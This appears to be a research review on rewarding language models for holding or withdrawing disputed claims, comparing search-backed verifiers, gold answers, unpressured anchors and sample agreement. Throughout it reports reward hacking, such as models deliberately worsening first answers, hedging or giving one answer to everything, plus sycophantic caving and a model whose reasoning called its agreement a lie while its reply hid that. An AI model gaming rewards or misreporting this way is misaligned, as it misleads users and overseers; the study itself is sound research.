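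Checking only the user's counterclaim isn't enough to set the reward. A bare challenge doesn't include a counterclaim, and rejecting one doesn't show that the assistant was right, because both answers can be wrong, as with Tchaikovsky and Brahms. Checking the counterclaim is still useful, because if the verifier accepts both it and the assistant's claim, as it might for the premiere dates of 1866 and 1868, the question is probably ambiguous and the trainer should leave it out.

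Judging only the disputed claim avoids the filler problem, because other true facts about the concerto no longer affect the score. The verifier decides whether the evidence supports "Bruch wrote the concerto", and a language model checks whether the second reply keeps the claim, withdraws it or commits to nothing. All 64 replies in a GRPO group can respond to the same first answer and share one verdict, which reduces the number of verifier calls. But a single mistaken verdict then affects the whole group. If the verifier wrongly rejects the claim about Bruch, every reply that keeps it scores badly.

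Judging the reply also introduces errors. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Another model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 if it explicitly rejected the user's claim to 0 if it asserted that claim as fact. A person who labelled 100 replies without seeing the judge's scores agreed with the judge on 88% of them about whether the reply was a 0.

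The judge should base its score on what the user sees. Tang and colleagues analysed collapses in models with visible reasoning and found the correct position still present in the reasoning in 50–89% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, correctly said that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, then agreed on the twelfth turn that the lights weigh them. Its reasoning contained a description of this agreement as a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out, so a reward that gave credit for the reasoning would have missed the failure.

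### Replies that commit to nothing

A reward that checks only for contradictions, such as Binary RAR, will normally give "You may be right, accounts differ" the same score of 1 as a reply that names Bruch. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to preserve the right answers the starting model already gave, but the starting model may give few right answers when challenged.

Suppose that after the objection, the starting model keeps Bruch in 20% of replies, commits to nothing in 50% and names Brahms in 30%. If β is small, the ideal solution to the training objective almost never names Brahms. The other two kinds of reply earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 2 to 5, and the model keeps Bruch 29% of the time and commits to nothing 71% of the time. No value of β can raise the share of replies that keep Bruch above 29%, and a larger β only holds that share closer to the original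 20%.

The result is worse if the verifier sometimes finds a contradiction where there is none. If this happens at random to 5% of the replies that keep Bruch and to none of the evasive ones, the average rewards are 0.95 and 1, respectively. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the ideal solution keeps Bruch only 10% of the time. With β at 0.001, as in the main Binary RAR run, it practically never does. Real training stops well short of these extremes, but it still moves toward evasive replies.

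There is some experimental evidence that models drift this way. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist claims of authority, using a reward with several parts, one of which penalised hedging and agreement with the user. When they removed that part, a combined score for the two behaviours rose from 0 to 0.287, while their measures of resistance to pressure and use of evidence barely changed. A reward can therefore appear to work on those measures while the model's replies become vaguer.

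For every reply, SPINE's judge separately records whether the correct claim still appears, which detects a model that never endorses the user's mistake but quietly drops the right answer. A trainer could use the same distinction, preferably with a few fixed scores. A fine scale of firmness might reward style, as Chen, Asai and colleagues' 0-to-10 accuracy rating did.

Suppose keeping the claim earns 1 if the verifier accepts it, and withdrawing it earns 1 if the verifier rejects it. At least one of these replies then has an expected reward of 0.5 or more, so a noncommittal reply that always earns less than 0.5 is never the best choice. This reward scheme also discourages honest uncertainty, which is one reason to consider rewarding stated confidence instead.

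### Rewarding improvement between turns

If the assistant is rewarded for improving its answer after a challenge, it can raise its reward by making its first answer worse. Suppose the reward is *r*₂ − *r*₁, where *r*₁ is the score of the first answer and *r*₂ the score of the second. The assistant could name Tchaikovsky at first and switch to Bruch as soon as the user objected. Users who didn't object would be left with the wrong answer.

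Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, observed this in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models wrote a program and then revised it, and each version's score was the share of unit tests it passed. The reward for both turns was

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + γ*r*₁

where γ sets how much credit the first version gets. With γ at 0, the models often deliberately lowered *r*₁. If each answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), the formula gives these rewards:

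| First and second answers | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then kept | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, then abandoned | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, then corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column gives more for being right throughout than for correcting a mistake, and Cho and colleagues found training unstable at that setting. With γ at 1, the models didn't learn to correct themselves, so the team chose 0.5. The trained Qwen model solved 45.0% of problems on its first attempt and 54.2% after revision. In the second turn, it corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of all problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 1.8%. The accuracy of its first answers didn't collapse, although, according to the table, starting with a mistake and correcting it still earned more than being right throughout. With longer training,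 the model might have learned to exploit this.

For factual disputes, it seems safer to hold the first answer constant while scoring the second. The trainer samples one first answer, adds the objection, then samples several second replies and compares them. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces charts, begins this way and optimises both turns together only in a later stage. Because the replies share a first answer, *r*₁ is the same for all of them. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so an improvement bonus cancels out and only *r*₂ separates the replies.

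When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen with the first answer held fixed, it corrected only 4.0% of problems in the second turn, compared with 11.0% under the combined reward. Both methods made correct answers wrong in 1.8% of problems. Holding the first answer fixed also doesn't fully protect its accuracy, because the same parameters produce both answers and training on the second can change the first. A trainer should therefore continue to measure first-answer accuracy and may need to reward it separately.

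*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another approach, SCoRe. It first trains the model to improve its second answer while a strong KL penalty limits changes to the first, then trains both. Cho and colleagues found that this penalty made training collapse in small models. When their Qwen model's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, so penalizing changes to the first answer also restricted changes to the second.

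Training on a single objection may not be enough. Tang and colleagues report that, on questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the mistake in 25% of conversations within five turns and in 65% within 25 turns. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share rose from 42% to 74%. These figures include the 2–3% of questions on which the models failed to state the correct position at the start. In mathematics, a model trained with SCoRe on two attempts improved only slightly in later attempts. One advantage of a factual dispute is that the disputed claim stays the same, so the trainer could reuse one verdict throughout a long conversation and average the reward over all the turns. The only extra work would be reading each reply.

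### How sure a model must be to hold its claim

Even if the trainer scores only the disputed claim, a verifier's errors can make a model withdraw too easily. Suppose again that keeping the claim earns 1 when the verifier accepts it, withdrawing it earns 1 when the verifier rejects it, and everything else earns 0. The verifier accepts a share *t* of true claims and *f* of false ones. If the model's claim has probability *p* of being true, the chance that the verifier accepts it is

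*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is also the expected reward for keeping the claim. The expected reward for withdrawing it is 1 minus this amount. Keeping the claim is therefore better when the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.5, which means

*p* > (0.5 − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

as long as *t* is greater than *f*. With a perfect verifier, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the model should keep any claim that is more likely true than false. Here *p* is the probability after the objection, since the objection itself may be evidence.

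In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections were right. If it accepted half of the claims, then out of every 200 it accepted 97 supported and 3 unsupported claims, and rejected 35 supported and 65 unsupported ones. It therefore accepted 97 of the 132 supported claims (*t* is about 0.73) and 3 of the 68 unsupported ones (*f* is about 0.04). These rates raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.66, so a model that is 60% sure of a claim would do better to withdraw it.

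This would affect ordinary cases. In the earlier example, an objection lowered the assistant's confidence in Bruch from 90% to 69%, just above the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that VeriScore accepts half of the claims. The next table varies that share and keeps the 97% and 65% fixed.

| Share of claims accepted | *t* | *f* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68%, as in the untrained model's answers to ordinary factual requests | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
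| 60%, as among the claims on which both annotators agreed | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 50%, as assumed above | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 43%, as in the untrained model's biographies | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims by design, but the 97% and 65% apply only to claims on which the annotators agreed. VeriScore had accepted about 60% of those, so 0.58 is the better estimate for that set. Disputed claims are probably harder to document than average, which would lower the share accepted and raise the threshold. The two percentages might also change.

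The human labels record whether the search results support a claim, not whether it is true, so some of the 65 rejections that count as right in the example may concern true claims. If 20 of them did, *t* would fall to 0.64, *f* would rise to 0.06, and the threshold for truth would be 0.76. Some of the 97 accepted claims may also be false because the web pages were wrong. If 10 of them were, *t* would be 0.71, *f* would be 0.17, and the threshold would fall from 0.66 to 0.61.

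A verifier gives a usable threshold, one between 0 and 1, only if it accepts more than half of true claims and fewer than half of false ones. On the research reports in *DeepFact*, VeriScore and SAFE accepted fewer than half of the true claims, so a model would get the most reward by withdrawing everything. GPT-Researcher accepted 78% of the false claims, so the model would get the most reward by never withdrawing. DeepFact-Eval's threshold was about 0.42, which slightly favours holding. All four verifiers accepted true claims more often than false ones, which is enough when a reward compares correct and incorrect replies by checking the claims in each, but not when the verifier's rejection of a claim directly rewards withdrawing it.

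One remedy is to check the reply's final answer, as a program checks the final number in a math problem. If the assistant switches to Brahms, the verifier judges Brahms. If the verifier's error rates are the same for both names, the answer more likely to be true has the higher expected reward, and the bias disappears. The bias returns if one answer is better documented than the other. For example, if a user wrongly names a famous violinist as the soloist in 1866, the many pages about that violinist might lead the verifier to accept the name.

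A trainer could instead bring the threshold back to 0.5 by changing the size of the rewards. With *t* at 0.73 and *f* at 0.04, the reward for keeping an accepted claim would have to be about 1.57 times the reward for withdrawing a rejected one. This is equivalent to the correction (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Standard GRPO would cancel the correction, so Cai, Wang and colleagues put the corrected values directly into the update.

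In tests on mathematics with added errors, the correction brought accuracy close to that of training with clean rewards. The method assumes that the error rates don't depend on the question or the reply, though it also worked in tests that broke this assumption. It becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close together. With VeriScore's values of 0.37 and 0.23 on research reports, the correction would multiply the difference between an acceptance and a rejection by about seven, and would amplify any mistakes by the same factor. No correction of this kind can fix the reward for a true claim that the verifier always rejects for lack of evidence.

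A generous reward for noncommittal replies can encourage too much hedging. By the same arithmetic, if these replies always earned 0.6, a model trained with VeriScore at the rates in the example would get the highest expected reward by hedging whenever it was between 52% and 80% sure of its claim.

### Keeping the user's wording out of the search

The verifier's error rates could also depend on how a user words an objection. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots that search the web with 100 questions built on false premises. The chatbots often accepted the premise and then looked for information that fitted it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting false premises, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. A verifier could make the same mistake if its search query contained a false premise, such as "why Brahms wrote the Violin Concerto No. 1 in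 G minor".

Telling the model to be careful may not be enough. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave search agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched. By one approximate measure, agents still adopted the hypothesis in 45% of the cases where they had opened evidence against it. The researchers then told agents to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer. Opening more opposing evidence didn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

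Dedicated fact checkers may be less vulnerable. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that biased prompts to Llama 3.1 changed about half of the retrieved documents but only 0–4% of the final verdicts. Chatbots may be more vulnerable because they have to answer a user rather than choose a verdict on a stated claim. Retrieved documents could still matter more for obscure claims, where only one or two relevant pages exist.

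The judgment can also depend on who appears to have made the claim. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions, presenting the second answer either as coming from a user who disagreed with the model or side by side with the first for comparison. Models endorsed the second answer more often when it came from the user. Detailed reasoning also made them easier to persuade, even when it led to a wrong conclusion, and casual objections persuaded them more easily than formal critiques did.

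These results suggest giving the verifier a neutral question, such as "Who wrote the Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, Op. 26?", and judging the model's and the user's answers against the same evidence. The verifier's input should not show which answer came from the user, and the order of the answers should vary, but it should still include any source the user mentions. If a doctor objects that a guideline changed in 2024, removing the reference along with the doctor's wording could hide the evidence that settles the dispute. The experiments support parts of this design, but none of them used it as a training reward.

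### Which disputes to include

A trainer can skip cases that the verifier can't settle. For the soloist in 1866, giving no reward would be better than treating missing evidence as a reason to withdraw Königslow's name. The trainer should base this decision on the disputed claim and make it before sampling any replies. If the decision depended on each reply, the model could learn to avoid low scores by making its replies too vague to check.

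Chen, Asai and colleagues applied a simple version of this filter by discarding prompts with fewer than three web pages. But a topic can have plenty of pages that don't mention the disputed detail, as the concerto does. A stricter filter would require evidence that directly supports or contradicts the claim, but it would also remove most of the obscure claims on which models are least reliable. It is an open question whether a model trained on well-documented disputes would behave sensibly in poorly documented ones.

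Skipping cases also changes the balance between right and wrong first answers. If 90% of the disputed claims were right, a model that never changed its answer would earn 90% of the possible reward, even with a perfect verifier. Using equal numbers of right and wrong claims would reduce this to 50%, but it would teach the model that objections are stronger evidence than they are. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the balanced set would be realistic only if users were nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, compared with four times in the earlier example. A trainer could start with the balanced set, then adjust the proportions to match real conversations if the rate of justified objections is known.

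Training only on challenges that offer no evidence could also teach the model to ignore what users say, because it can only check its memory again. The trainer should pair each of these challenges with one that cites evidence about the same claim. For example, if the model correctly answers "Bruch", one user could simply object and another could quote a misprinted programme that names Brahms. If it wrongly answers "Tchaikovsky", one user could simply object and another could quote a correct encyclopedia entry. A model that either always trusted or always ignored quoted sources would get one of these cases wrong.

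Of the remedies, this one has the closest existing test, because Mohsin and colleagues combined user pressure with evidence for opposite answers. Their reward compared replies with answers the model had given without pressure, so the experiment supports the choice of training examples but provides little evidence about search-backed verdicts.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A reply doesn't have to either keep a claim or withdraw it. The assistant could say that Bruch wrote the concerto and that it is 90% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces a reward for answers of this kind, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes as

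reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. The model earns most on average by stating its true probability of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula by averaging over users with different tolerances for risk.

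If the model states its probability *p* honestly, its expected reward is *p*². Keeping Bruch at 60% confidence would earn 0.36 on average, and switching to Brahms at 5% would earn 0.0025. An answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. Unlike Binary RAR, this reward therefore gives the model no reason to switch to a vague reply, and it has no fixed threshold below which the model should withdraw.

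A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, so a model trained to choose its answers under it could learn to give wrong answers with almost no confidence rather than risk a large loss. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward on tasks that include factual questions, but it trains the model only to state its confidence in an answer it has already given. This is similar to a dispute, where the first answer is fixed and the assistant has to decide how far to trust it.

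A search-backed verifier would distort the model's stated confidence. The model would learn to state the chance that the verifier accepts the claim, which is *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. With the values of *t* and *f* from the example, a claim that is 90% likely to be true would get a stated confidence of 67%, and even a certain one would get only 73%. A trainer who knew *t* and *f* could correct for this, but not if the error rates differed from topic to topic. An assistant could then seem unsure of a fact it remembers perfectly well, just because the fact is poorly documented.

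## Attempts to train holding and withdrawing directly

Several research groups have trained models on disputes instead of first answers. Most used gold answers to decide which answer the model should hold. Of the two groups that avoided outside labels, one used the answer the model gives when unchallenged, and the other used agreement among many samples of its replies. A limited literature search found no study that used a search-backed verifier to reward replies to a challenge.

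### Training a model only to resist

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had two small models discuss trivia questions with known answers from the TriviaQA dataset. At each turn, the speaking model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion or resist the other side, so every conversation branched into a tree. A reply's score was the number of correct answers in that reply and in all the replies that followed from it. A reply like "I disagree" could therefore score well without stating an answer, if it led to correct answers later.

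The researchers paired better and worse replies to the same message and trained models on them, ending with DPO. One version learned only from pairs that rewarded resisting a wrong answer, one only from pairs that rewarded accepting a right one, and one from an equal mix. In half of the test conversations, the model had the right answer and the other speaker pushed a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

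| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1%, 40.1% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9%, 43.5% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2%, 55.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% |

The last column can mislead when read alone. After resist-only training, a challenge lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points, but the model had become much worse at answering in the first place. Some of its training runs had ended with a model that refused to answer questions. In two smaller models, resist-only training made right answers more stable but cut the acceptance of right corrections by about 40 points. Balanced training improved resistance in all three models and mostly preserved acceptance, although Mistral-7B's fell from 65.6% to 59.2%.

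Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a model with balanced training decides whether to change its answer. They could predict its decision with 96% accuracy, almost entirely from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the other speaker's. The training had taught it to compare the two answers and pick the more plausible one. This works for Tchaikovsky and Bruch if the model half-remembers that Bruch wrote the concerto. A model that has never encountered either Königslow or David as the soloist has no basis for comparing them, and a more accurate reward would not change that unless the model could search before replying.

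Later work returned to one-sided training. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, created 11,190 conversations from the science questions in ARC-Challenge. In each one, the model's first answer is right and the user insists on a wrong option. A stronger model, given the correct answer, writes the rebuttal, and the smaller model learns to imitate it. This method, Pressure-Tune, raised the share of wrong suggestions that the model rejected from 0.7% to 60.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 29.6% to 85.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on unchallenged questions barely changed in either model.

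Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models stay responsive to valid feedback, but the user in their conversation tests never suggests a right answer. Even when the model's first answer is wrong, the user proposes a different wrong one, so a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. Given what happened to Llama-3.1-70B, Pressure-Tune could well have made its models harder to correct.

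### Rewarding the right final answer

Training can also reward the final reply directly by comparing it with a gold answer, whether the model held or changed its first answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SMART. The method first searches many possible chains of reasoning about a dispute, then uses reinforcement learning to reward a correct final answer and, separately, each step that leaves the model less uncertain about the correct answer. When users objected to right answers, SMART raised accuracy after the challenge by 31.9 to 46.4 points in three 7-billion-parameter models. LLaMA2's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 51.6%.

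Beigi and colleagues then took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly, and had the user hesitantly suggest the right answer:

| Training | Right corrections accepted by LLaMA2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of disagreeing with users | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, rewarding only the final answer | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The second row shows why an accurate reward may not be enough. GRPO would have rewarded the model for accepting a valid correction, but the user was wrong in every type of dispute in the training data. Even with a perfect verifier, the model could therefore earn the reward by distrusting users.

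SMART also trained on these types of dispute and did much better, which suggests that rewarding the reasoning helps, but the advantage may not be robust. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) rebuilt SMART for a different small model and a set of true-or-false questions. The share of answers that changed under pressure fell only from 23% to 17%, which was not statistically significant. The rebuilt version differed from the original in several ways, so it isn't an exact replication.

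### Yielding and updating as separate targets

Ma and colleagues tested whether four models would hold right answers and withdraw wrong ones. They used four sets of questions with gold answers: TruthfulQA, PopQA, EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). If a model's first answer was right, the user replied, "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?" This message gives no evidence but names an alternative, so the results may not carry over to a challenge that does neither. If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one, which began either "Here is a reference note" or "I think".

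Before any special training, the models behaved as follows, averaged over the four sets:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

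The same note persuaded every model less, on average, when the user presented it as a personal view. The gap was widest on EX-FEVER, where Qwen3-8B corrected 81.2% of its mistakes after a reference note and 45.6% after the user's version. On TruthfulQA, the user's version worked slightly better. Real users seldom label their evidence as a reference note, so training data should include evidence in users' own words.

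Evidence can also be hard to use. On TruthfulQA, no model corrected more than 17% of its mistakes when given reference notes. One question is about the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. According to the note, Nauru is the third-smallest country, at 8.1 square miles, and Monaco, the second-smallest, covers 0.80. The model has to infer from this that the answer is Nauru. A trainer who assumes that any relevant note settles a dispute would treat a wrong answer here as stubbornness, when the model may have failed to make that inference.

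Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways: to resist wrong answers, to update on evidence, and to do both. Here are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the sets, in percentage points:

| Questions and training | Giving up right answers | Correcting after a reference note | Correcting after the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER, resist | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
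| EX-FEVER, update | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA, resist | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA, update | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| AQuA, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Training Llama-3.1 to resist on EX-FEVER therefore reduced its corrections more than it increased its resistance. If its initial accuracy on the test questions was near the 80% measured earlier on similar questions, the trained model corrected only about a quarter of its mistakes after a reference note. Joint training removed this trade-off on EX-FEVER but not on AQuA, where the model became more likely to give up right answers.

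Training only to resist reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse. Joint training still left one measure better and another worse in seven of the 16. That count overstates the remaining trade-off because it includes any decline, however small. On EX-FEVER, Gemma gave up right answers 15.4 points less often after joint training, but a half-point drop in one measure of updating was enough to include it in the seven. Three more of the seven came from Qwen3-8B, which yielded more often on all four question sets even after training only to resist, so the training itself seems to have failed in that model.

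The models' internal activity partly explains the trade-off. The 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and questions. The average changes in activity also pointed in similar directions. Some of this similarity may arise because Ma and colleagues compared each kind of message with no second message, so both changes include the effect of receiving any reply. When they removed the shared part of the two directions and adjusted the models' activity along what remained, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. Lee's results suggest another approach, since the signal that linked correcting with caving in short replies no longer linked them when the model had room to reason.

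### The unpressured answer as the label

Mohsin and colleagues trained models without gold answers, so they could include political and other opinions as well as mathematics and physics. For each question they wrote two passages supporting opposite positions. They call a model pressure-independent if, given the same passage, its replies have the same distribution with and without pressure. They call it evidence-responsive if swapping the passage for the opposing one changes its replies, whatever the pressure. Both conditions are needed because a model that ignored the passages would meet the first.

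The starting model first answers from each passage with no user opinion in the prompt. This answer becomes the anchor. The prompt then adds a user who asserts one of the positions as a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate, and GRPO rewards the new reply according to its relation to the anchor. A small language model estimates whether one text contradicts or implies the other. The reward has five terms:

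| Term | What earns or loses reward |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Not contradicting the anchor |
| Context fidelity | Saying what the anchor implies |
| Position consistency | When the passage opposes the user, saying what the anchor implies and not contradicting it |
| Agreement penalty | A loss for hedging or endorsing the user's position |
| Factual correctness | For mathematics and physics, the same calculation as context fidelity |

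The factual term gives the anchor more weight in fields where the researchers expected the anchor to be right. Despite its name, the term doesn't check facts against any source outside the model.

Training only slightly increased how often models kept their position, because they usually did so already. The average across seven models rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. Removing individual reward terms had clearer effects. Without the pressure term, a score for how far replies drifted under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the position consistency term, the measured difference between replies to opposite passages fell from 0.42 to 0.24. These scores use the same kind of text comparison as the reward, so they partly measure how well the models learned to satisfy it.

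Tests with other forms of pressure give more independent evidence. When the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, five models gave in 16 to 17 percentage points less often after training than before. Llama-3.1-8B went from 71.5% to 55.0%. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the reduction was at most 4 points. Four of the models caved in 1.8% to 6.2% of cases before training and 0.7% to 1.9% after, while the fifth had never caved. Training therefore had little caving to remove on this test. The starting rates are surprisingly low, since Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B lost 60% of its right answers after a bare objection, whereas here it caved in 1.8% of cases. The models had also never practised defending a claim they had already made, because the pressure in training always came before their first answer.

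### How an anchor preserves mistakes

Suppose a model is asked, without any pressure, who wrote the Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, and it answers "Tchaikovsky". That answer becomes the anchor. A user then says, correctly but without evidence, that Bruch wrote it. The model loses reward if it switches to Bruch, because that contradicts the anchor, and earns full reward for resisting pressure if it insists on Tchaikovsky. A verifier that searched for the composer would easily find Bruch and reward the switch.

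Viewed as a verifier, an anchor accepts every first answer, right or wrong. Both *t* and *f* are therefore 1 and *J* is 0, so the label doesn't show which first answers the model should keep. Mohsin and colleagues partly avoid this by putting a passage in the prompt, so the anchor can change when the evidence does. Their anchor should be right whenever the passage is right and the model reads it correctly. An ordinary dispute has no passage, so the anchor is only what the model remembers.

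### Agreement among samples

Mytsyk and colleagues also avoid gold answers, but take their label from a group of 64 replies to the same prompt. Their reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each reply answers a true-or-false question and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". An answer then earns

log(its actual share of the group / its predicted share)

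plus a score for the accuracy of the reply's own prediction. Suppose that a user attributes the concerto to Brahms, 60% of the replies say this is false, and every reply had predicted an even split. Saying "false" earns log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and saying "true" earns log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The predictions matter because they should come to include the effect of the user's opinion. Once a model expects many replies to side with the user, siding with the user is no longer surprisingly common.

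Before training, the small model SmolLM3-3B changed 23% of its answers when the prompt included a user's opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. When trained on gold answers with the same algorithm, it changed 5%, and its accuracy rose by 17 points instead of 13. The test had only 100 questions, so the differences between the two methods amount to a few answers. When a model already knows most of the answers, training on agreement may work almost as well as training on gold answers.

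The method produced no significant reduction in changes on these questions in three of the four other models. It also used about eighty times as much computing as fine-tuning on labelled examples, which reduced changes to 1%.

A model can also get a perfect stability score by giving the same answer to everything. This happened when Mytsyk and colleagues removed the score for accurate predictions, and accuracy fell to about 50%. It also happened under the full reward in Phi-3, the other successful model, and they had to use gold answers to choose an earlier checkpoint by hand. In theory, a group that always states the opposite of the truth gets the same reward as one that always tells the truth, so they rely on the starting model being mostly honest.

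Shared mistakes are the more practical danger. If most samples wrongly name Tchaikovsky, and more of them do so than the group predicted, the reward reinforces the mistake. If all 64 name him and predict that they will, every reply gets zero reward and the mistake stays.

### A verifier compared with the other labels

| Source of the label | Used by | When it is wrong | Disputes it covers | How a model could exploit it |
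|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | The reference is outdated or the question ambiguous | Questions with an answer prepared in advance | Mentioning the reference answer without asserting it |
| Unpressured answer | Mohsin and colleagues | The model was wrong to begin with | Almost any, including opinions | Wording that misleads the text comparison |
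| Agreement among samples | Mytsyk and colleagues | The samples share a mistake | Questions with short answers that a program can count | Giving one answer to everything |
| Search-backed verifier | No study found | Evidence is missing, misread or false | Claims that the web documents | Vague or irrelevant true statements |

The earlier figures allow a rough comparison of an anchor's labels with a verifier's. In Lee's test, Qwen3-4B answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly, so an anchor would mislabel the other 340 answers as ones to keep. A verifier with VeriScore's error rates from the audit by Amatya and colleagues would reject about 125 of the right answers and accept 24 of the wrong ones, for 149 wrong labels. With VeriScore's error rates on research reports, it would produce 494 wrong labels, more than the anchor's 340.

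An anchor's labels also become more accurate as the model does. If a share *a* of the disputed answers is right, the anchor mislabels 1 − *a* of them, and the verifier mislabels *a*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. With *t* at 0.81 and *f* at 0.07, the anchor makes fewer mistakes once *a* exceeds 83%, so search could make the labels worse for a strong assistant answering easy questions. But all of the anchor's wrong labels reward the model for holding false claims, so it cannot train a model to withdraw one unless the prompt contains new evidence. Most of the verifier's wrong labels push the model to give up true claims. Both calculations treat support in the search results as truth.

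The best reason to accept a verifier's mistakes is that it can check more of the claims people dispute. The studies that used gold answers trained on trivia, multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, but people also argue with assistants about details in long answers that no answer key covers. Agreement among samples and unpressured answers can be used for more of these disputes, but neither adds information from outside the model. A search-backed verifier does, and it is the only one of the four methods that can detect a recent change, such as a guideline revised last month.

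How easily a model can exploit the reward depends more on how the reward uses the label than on where the label comes from. A model can satisfy a gold answer by hedging or a verifier by adding filler. A search-backed verifier is also vulnerable because people outside the training process can write the pages it reads.

### The closest existing systems

The closest work trains the fact checker or scores answers to ordinary questions. He et al. used reinforcement learning to train a verifier with a search tool, but no user challenged it. *OpenFC* (2026) does something similar on the live web. Its model decides when to search, which pages to open and when to stop, with at most 30 tool calls per claim. The system removes undated pages and pages dated after the claim's cut-off. It also blocks professional fact-checking sites so the model can't copy a published verdict.

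Other work studies rewards for models that search before they answer. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) argues that such rewards need to be robust, verifiable and efficient, and that a language model's preference between two answers is open to hacking. It covers short and long question answering rather than disputes. A trainer could combine such rewards with the conversations from the studies above, but nobody appears to have reported doing so.

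### An experiment to test the verifier directly

The most informative test would use questions that have gold answers but hide those answers from the verifier. Researchers could then train with the verifier's labels and grade the result with reliable ones. They would train several copies of one model on the same disputes and change only the source of the reward:

| Copy | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
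| 1 | Gold answer |
| 2 | Search-backed verifier |
| 3 | Gold answer with random errors at the verifier's measured rates |
| 4 | The model's unpressured answer |

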